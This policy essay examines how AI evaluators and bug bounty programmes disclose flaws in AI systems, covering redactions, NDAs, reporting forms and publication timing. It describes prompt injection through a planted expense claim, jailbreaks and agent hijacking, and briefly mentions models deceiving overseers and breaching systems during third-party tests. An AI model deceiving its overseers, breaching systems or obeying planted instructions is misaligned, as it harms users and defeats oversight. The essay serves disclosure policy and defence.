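Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that an evaluator's evidence is often more useful than its verdict. She has worked on METR's investigations but wrote in a personal capacity in September, before the November redactions. In her view, researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and companies' safety claims are too vague to verify cleanly. She concludes that an outside evaluator should work like a scientist and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible.

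If an evaluator published a full account of its evidence and methods, outsiders would still have to trust that it was not lying about what it saw, but they could form their own views on the difficult scientific questions. They could also better judge whether the evaluator had done careful work, which is hard to tell when a developer hires a friendly evaluator that produces only a favourable verdict.

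Cotra also hopes published evidence would bring in scientists who have less to gain from rapid AI development than company staff do. She thinks it would help developers copy each other's safety practices, since social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately.

That last benefit is close to the harm that Anthropic wants to prevent, because in both cases a competitor learns something useful. The two goals conflict less when the evidence is about safety. If a developer explains how it caught a model deceiving its overseers, a competitor that copies the method will mostly become safer. But a competitor might use estimates of algorithmic progress mainly to go faster. METR's November assessment was about the speed of research, probably one of the hardest subjects on which to follow Cotra's advice. A developer would have less excuse for redacting a report on its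 safeguards as heavily, except for the details that attackers could use.

Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some material and that they lack the time to publish everything. She cites as a good example an earlier METR investigation in which the team explained its methods but withheld its prompts and code.

### What evaluators can learn without permission

An evaluator can avoid these restrictions by working without the developer's help. METR lists 15 reports on the capabilities of particular models. It wrote 12 in partnership with developers and marks the other three "no company involvement". Those three came out in the first half of 2025 and covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download many of their models. METR was in roughly the same position as the finder who installed the payroll product at home, because it could run the models on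 its own terms and did not have to show anyone a draft.

Such tests show what a released model can do, but not how a developer's staff use a stronger model that is still secret, or how quickly the next one is improving. To learn that, METR needed Anthropic's internal data and time with its researchers, and could get neither without the company's consent. An evaluator with this kind of access therefore has less freedom to publish than one that tests only released models.

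In principle, even a heavily redacted report can be better than no inside access. The evaluator can still publish whatever it learned from public sources, so redactions alone cannot leave readers with less information than they would have had without that access. But readers may be worse off if the evaluator softens its other criticisms to keep its access, or if they mistake a limited assessment for a finding that the system is safe.

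METR's disclosures suggest that the first danger is real, though modest so far. In the Frontier Risk Report it admitted that it left out some unflattering claims, and in November it noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny. It also disclosed that a member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

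Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment, but it cannot repeat an assessment like the one in November unless Anthropic gives it access again. This is a kind of operational dependence that financial rules do not remove.

### Who needs whom?

A reader commented under the summary of METR's Frontier Risk Report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This was probably true of the pilot, which a company could leave without public consequences, but it may be becoming less true. In September, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company that has made such promises would have to explain why it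 had no evaluator.

The supply of evaluators also affects what publication rights they can negotiate. The Frontier Model Forum observes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models. While evaluators are scarce, one with a good reputation can ask for better terms, because a developer that refuses will struggle to find an equally credible replacement. As more firms enter the field, developers will have more choice, and some may prefer whichever evaluator asks for the fewest rights to publish, as clients who want a "clean" penetration test can already do.

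A public body can face the same problem. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British government's AI safety institute for testing. The institute does not need a developer's goodwill to survive, but it could not test the model before release without Anthropic's cooperation. White's letter three months later praised Anthropic's work with the institute, so the refusal did not end the relationship.

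An evaluator probably has the most bargaining power before it starts work. It has learned no secrets and can walk away, while the developer may already want the credibility of an outside assessment. After ten weeks, the evaluator has spent much of its budget and promised not to reveal what it saw. If the developer then drops a planned check or redacts a key figure, the evaluator can complain only as far as the agreement allows. Before it accepts any access, the evaluator therefore needs to secure the right to disclose redactions, cancelled checks and an early end to the work.

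## Uninvited reports of AI flaws, and how those flaws differ from software bugs

An evaluator can negotiate the terms before accepting access, but a member of the public who comes across a flaw in a chatbot has usually only clicked "agree" when she opened her account. She may not know whether the developer would count what she found as a flaw.

Researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. The target and the tool were new, but this was an ordinary break-in, so the arguments about the payroll flaw apply to it unchanged.

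Suppose the payroll vendor adds an assistant, built on another company's AI model, that reads expense claims and answers questions about pay. In a prompt injection, a thief might hide an instruction in a claim, and the assistant might follow it and reveal somebody's salary. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model does something its developer meant to block. If the assistant describes a tax allowance that does not exist, that is a hallucination. A prompt injection lets one person attack another through the product, much like the missing check. Jailbreaks and hallucinations usually don't, so companies are less willing to treat them as security flaws.

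### What AI companies accept

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the reporting rules of 264 companies that make products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the companies from lists by the market analyst Gartner, then searched for the rules on company websites, bounty platforms and search engines. At 96 companies (36%) they found no way to report a flaw. The other 168 had at least a contact address, and 48 of them (18% of the whole sample) mentioned AI flaws.

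The researchers then counted how often those policies accepted or excluded each kind of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

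The percentages cover only the policies that mention each flaw, so a single company can change them noticeably. (For hallucination, the paper's introduction gives 17%, but one out of seven is 14%.) The ten companies that accept prompt injection are 71% of the 14 that mention it, but only 21% of the 48 that mention AI flaws and 4% of the full sample. A company whose policy does not mention AI flaws may still fix them, as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did with a prompt injection.

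Eight companies excluded flaws that they said had no demonstrable effect on security, seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a model, and five, including Meta, excluded flaws that nobody could reproduce consistently. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* adds that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, and that it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. That difficulty matters when a programme pays only the first person to report a flaw.

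Companies can reasonably refuse to pay a reward for these reasons, but the reasons only weakly support ignoring a report. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of publicly reported AI incidents at the companies they could match, while only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems under their disclosure rules. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overrepresents harms that make good stories. Even so, many people who notice these harms have no obvious place to report them.

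### One form for many recipients

A finder who locates one reporting channel may still need to use others. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies such as CERT/CC, and databases of AI incidents. Nine allow public disclosure, eight coordinate with other organisations, and three allow anonymous reports. The nine that allow disclosure include programmes run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so finders may not be able to choose when they publish.

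The forms range from seven fields to 53 and classify flaws differently. Researchers who found a flaw in several companies' models told the team they had to enter much the same information repeatedly. Few forms have a field for whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said they needed this information to decide what to handle first.

FLARE-AI is the team's attempt at a single form. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could someone with bad intentions use it, and does it involve child sexual abuse material? The first two answers determine which questions come next. If the third answer is yes, the form directs the finder to the proper authorities instead, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

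Only six fields are required. The form turns the answers into a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests who should receive it. The finder can download the report and send it herself, or select recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies and databases. FLARE-AI keeps no copy. For the payroll assistant, one submission could reach both the model's developer and CERT/CC.

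Forty-nine experts from 32 organisations commented on the design, and some security researchers tried it on flaws they had found earlier. The team has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI does not publish reports or set a date for anyone else to do so. If a finder sends a dangerous flaw to 20 organisations, it could leak from any of them.

### What bounty participants may publish

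The large developers pay for reports of some AI flaws, but their terms differ sharply. In March 2026 OpenAI started a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks such as attackers hijacking an AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf. It excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI runs private programmes for certain harms (OpenAI, 2026). In July OpenAI made its private bounty for biological risks permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Participants sign an NDA, which in the April version covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

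The terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* are similar. The company pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, if it produces detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has resolved it. Anthropic may publish whatever participants submit.

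Google announced a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we’re securing the AI frontier*). SecurityWeek reports that it pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data. In the February 2025 version of its general bounty rules, Google asks for "reasonable advance notice" before publication. A finder who publishes too early will usually lose the reward, but the rules do not mention an NDA.

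| Programme | May a participant publish? | Promise not to sue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws (rules from July 2024) | Once OpenAI authorises it, which it aims to do within 90 days | Yes, if the finder follows the rules |
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks (2026) | No | None in the announcement |
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks (May 2026) | Only with Anthropic's consent | None in the programme's terms |
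| Google, general rules (February 2025) | Yes, after reasonable notice | None; testing must be lawful |

OpenAI's 90 days are a target for its own staff, not a disclosure deadline, so a finder who publishes on day 91 without the company's permission still breaks the rules. A later OpenAI policy, dated November 2025, asks finders of security flaws to stay silent until there is a fix or "sufficient mitigation", and then to agree on a timetable. It excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations. The request for silence therefore doesn't cover someone who reports a jailbreak outside the private bounties, but that person also gets no commitment about when OpenAI will act.

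Private bounties, like others that require secrecy, put the finder in much the same position as a hired tester. There are good reasons to keep biological jailbreaks secret, but the strictest terms apply only to finders who cooperate. Anyone who hasn't agreed to them can post a jailbreak on social media, and Longpre and colleagues note that many people do, sometimes irresponsibly.

Developers may also be starting to need these finders less. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of building a method for finding jailbreaks that matched or exceeded the combined efforts of its bounty participants. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a comparison between an automated system and the bounties the company ran against its biological safeguards from April to September. If the system keeps working that well, outsiders will have less leverage to ask for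 better publication terms. The public would also learn less, because the company decides whether to disclose the flaws its own system finds.

### A 90-day wait in 2023

An earlier case shows that the disclosure process for software bugs can also work for AI flaws. In July 2023 a team that included Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, both of Google DeepMind, found that they could get ChatGPT to repeat passages from its training data, including some that contained people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30, waited the 90 days that are usual for software, and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on November 28.

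The wait gave OpenAI time to respond, and publication let other developers and the people whose data was involved learn of the problem. But the researchers pointed out that blocking their method of extracting memorised text would not fix the flaw, because the model would still contain that text.

### Legal protection for finders

A finder who has signed no agreement may still worry about legal action. Piao and colleagues found some kind of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws and 18% of those that do not. By those shares, about 54 companies in the whole sample, or one in five, offer some kind of safe harbour.

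In the July 2024 version of its bounty rules, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model behaviour, although it paid no reward for most such research. Anthropic's older programme for security reports, which closed to new submissions in May 2026, used the "gold standard" safe harbour of the bounty platform HackerOne. The programme record that Anthropic (2026) left on HackerOne had a blank entry for a separate AI safe harbour. That gives a cautious researcher nothing to rely on, though it does not mean that the company would sue.

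New laws have done little to help so far. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, Disclose.io (2026) reviewed ten American state bills on advanced AI and found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research. The bills regulate developers, not researchers, but could still affect research. Michigan's bill, for example, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model". A developer with that duty might block requests that look like attacks, including those from people testing systems with permission.

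A developer that promises not to sue can still close the finder's account, which ends her research if the model runs only on the developer's machines. A useful safe harbour for AI would therefore have to protect access as well.

### When is an AI flaw fixed?

The payroll vendor can stop the attack by adding the missing check, but a developer that retrains a model or adds a filter may only make a failure rarer. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* make a related distinction between a security loophole, which needs a fix, and an abuse risk, which is often part of a useful feature and needs protections that limit large-scale misuse.

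The benefit of a lower failure rate depends on how many times someone can try to cause a failure. If each attempt causes one with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of success in 20 attempts | Attempts needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, before the mitigation | Over 99.9% | 4 |
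| 5% | 64% | 45 |
| 1% | 18% | 230 |

Suppose the mitigation cuts the failure rate from 50% to 5%. For a flaw that harms ordinary users by accident, this prevents nine failures in ten. A determined attacker now needs about 45 attempts instead of four for a 90% chance of success, but software can make those attempts in minutes. The developer can make this harder by spotting repeated attempts and closing the account, but attackers can spread their attempts across accounts. Some attacks don't need repeated attempts against the same target. A thief who sends a booby-trapped expense claim once to each of 1,000 employers can expect to succeed about 50 times.

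OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of agent hijacking only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold saves staff from chasing rare accidents. But if a mitigation lowered an attack's success rate from 60% to 40%, the programme would no longer accept reports of it.

The result may not last either. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, recommend checking that a fix has not created new problems and continuing to test after release, because threats and users' behaviour change. A developer that replaces its model every few months may also bring back an old weakness without noticing.

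All this counts against making publication depend on a fix. The developer could spend years saying in good faith that it was still working on the flaw, or declare it fixed after a modest improvement. Setting a date in advance avoids arguments over whether the flaw is fixed, which is one reason Project Zero replaced its 90+30 rule in November 2026 with Full X, under which a fix no longer changes the publication date. However, the attack will often still work some of the time on the chosen date. The finder can reduce the danger by publishing what kind of failure she found and how often it occurred before and after the mitigation, without the exact wording that triggers it. Customers could then judge the remaining risk, and other researchers could check the figures.

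### Hosted models and released weights

When a developer runs the model itself, it can change the model or its filters for every customer without anyone having to install anything. If the developer behind the payroll assistant blocks the prompt injection on day 20, every employer is protected that day. With almost no patch gap, there is little reason to wait another 30 days after the repair, as Anthropic usually does for software. Attackers also can't compare the old and new versions, as they can with ordinary software, because they don't have access to the files.

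However, "every customer" may be too simple. Longpre and colleagues point out that people can reach Claude, for example, through a website, other companies' products or their own software, and can use several versions and modes. A filter on the website might not protect the payroll assistant. Developers told the team they needed to know the exact version and means of access, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name.

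A developer can also easily keep quiet about a repair on its own servers. OpenAI generally assigns public catalogue numbers to flaws in software that it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers. That is reasonable if the numbers are only meant to tell customers to install something, but an employer might also want to know that the assistant was revealing salaries until day 20, so that it could check its records and tell its staff. A short wait followed by a public notice therefore suits hosted systems, since the notice exposes few people to new attacks.

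Released weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, have the opposite problem. The developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who has downloaded the old one can keep using it. OpenAI tried to measure this danger in advance by testing a deliberately misused copy of gpt-oss, as described in the previous section.

For such a model, the value of delaying publication depends on who would be harmed. Employers who run the payroll assistant on their own machines want to stop thieves from hijacking it. They can install a new version or add a filter, so they benefit from having the fix ready before publication. Other companies that adapt the model would also need time because its flaws can spread to their versions, which Longpre and colleagues list as a problem for future work. But someone who wants to use the weights to do harm has no reason to install a safer version, so a fix developed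 during a 90-day wait would not stop him. In that case, the finder has to decide whether the method is safe to publish at all, and she can warn the public that the weakness exists without waiting for a patch.

### Flaws that many models share

Developers train models in similar ways, and one jailbreak can work on several companies' products. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same flaw. If a finder tells only one company, which repairs its model and agrees to publication, attackers and users of the other companies' models learn about the jailbreak at the same time.

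Bounty terms can make this worse. A participant in Anthropic's jailbreak programme may not disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without the company's consent. Read literally, this rule stops her from warning OpenAI that the same jailbreak works on its model. OpenAI's NDA for biological findings creates the same problem for a participant who wants to warn Anthropic. Both companies could solve this by allowing participants to report a shared flaw privately to any affected developer.

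The payroll vendor can restrict what its assistant may look up, but it cannot retrain another company's model. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors that build on another company's model either forward reports to the model's developer or tell finders which model they use. In their sample, 48% of companies that provide models mentioned AI flaws or included AI products in their rules, so a forwarded report might reach a developer with no clear process for handling it.

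The flaw may also lie in the software that connects models to other systems. In November 2026 the security firm Alt Security described dozens of flaws in products built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that lets AI assistants work with other programs. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that all five flaws the firm had made public had fixes, while many of those it had reported privately did not yet. These figures do not show whether publicity prompted the fixes or the firm waited for each fix before publishing the flaw.

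Companies that learn of a flaw at about the same time may still disclose it at different times. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July 2026 that their models had breached systems during its tests. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular regarded the breaches as one issue, but the companies disclosed them separately, with Google last. The first company to disclose risks looking like the only one with a problem, so each has some reason to let another go first.

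When several companies share a flaw, the case for a coordinator and a common publication date is stronger, as with the component that 20 payroll companies had copied. A shared flaw may justify waiting longer to publish than a flaw in one hosted model would, but not waiting for the slowest company to fix it.

### Details that stay dangerous

Once every employer has installed the patch, a description of the payroll flaw is mainly of historical interest. But instructions for making a dangerous pathogen would still be dangerous after the developer had blocked the jailbreak that produced them, because the repair changes only the model.

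A warning that the model had produced the instructions would hurry the developer and help users protect themselves as well as publishing the instructions would. The finding can be published without the method, as in an evaluator's report. The harmful output should stay private regardless of the deadline, as should any prompt that would still produce it from this model or another.

The NDAs go much further than this argument requires. OpenAI's April challenge asked participants to find one prompt that would get answers to all five of its biological questions. A successful participant could safely reveal that she had found one, when she reported it and how long OpenAI took to respond, without revealing the questions, the prompt or the answers. The NDA bars her from publishing even those facts. Anthropic's terms similarly cover information about the models and safeguards that participants test,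 not just the dangerous material.

Keeping the method secret may also become less useful over time. If Anthropic's automated system can match hundreds of human participants, attackers with similar tools may find some of the same jailbreaks. This is a reason to publish the general weakness sooner, so that other developers can look for it, but it doesn't justify publishing the pathogen instructions, because each additional person who can read them adds to the danger even if a few already know them.

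This difference is a reason to split a finding in two. The existence and seriousness of the flaw can have an ordinary publication deadline. The dangerous details can go to the developer, and where necessary to a coordinator or government body able to protect them, with no publication date.

### Findings that give attackers nothing to exploit

Some findings about AI contain no method of attack. An outsider might measure how often a model gives wrong medical advice, show that it can do a task its developer said it couldn't, or discover that a company has not carried out a test it promised. The survey finding by Piao and colleagues that 96 companies had no visible channel for reports is another example.

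In the earlier comparison of waiting and publishing, *p* was the chance that publication would give a flaw to a new attacker. Here *p* is close to zero, so an embargo doesn't protect users. It does protect the company from embarrassment, and customers may spend those 90 days relying on a model or a promise that the finder already knows is unreliable.

A short notice period can still be useful for checking facts. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some companies' reporting channels, and a company could correct such a mistake in a few days. But the company does not need time to repair anything before the public reads an accurate account of what it did, and it can publish its reply on the same day.

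The label on a finding does not determine whether publication should be delayed, though. Evidence that one model is unusually good at breaking into computers could help criminals choose which model to use, and the developer might need a few weeks to add safeguards. Attackers who read that a company checks suspicious activity only on weekdays would know to strike on a Saturday. The company could close that gap, so withholding the schedule for a short time would protect users. The finding that its monitoring was inadequate could still be published at once.
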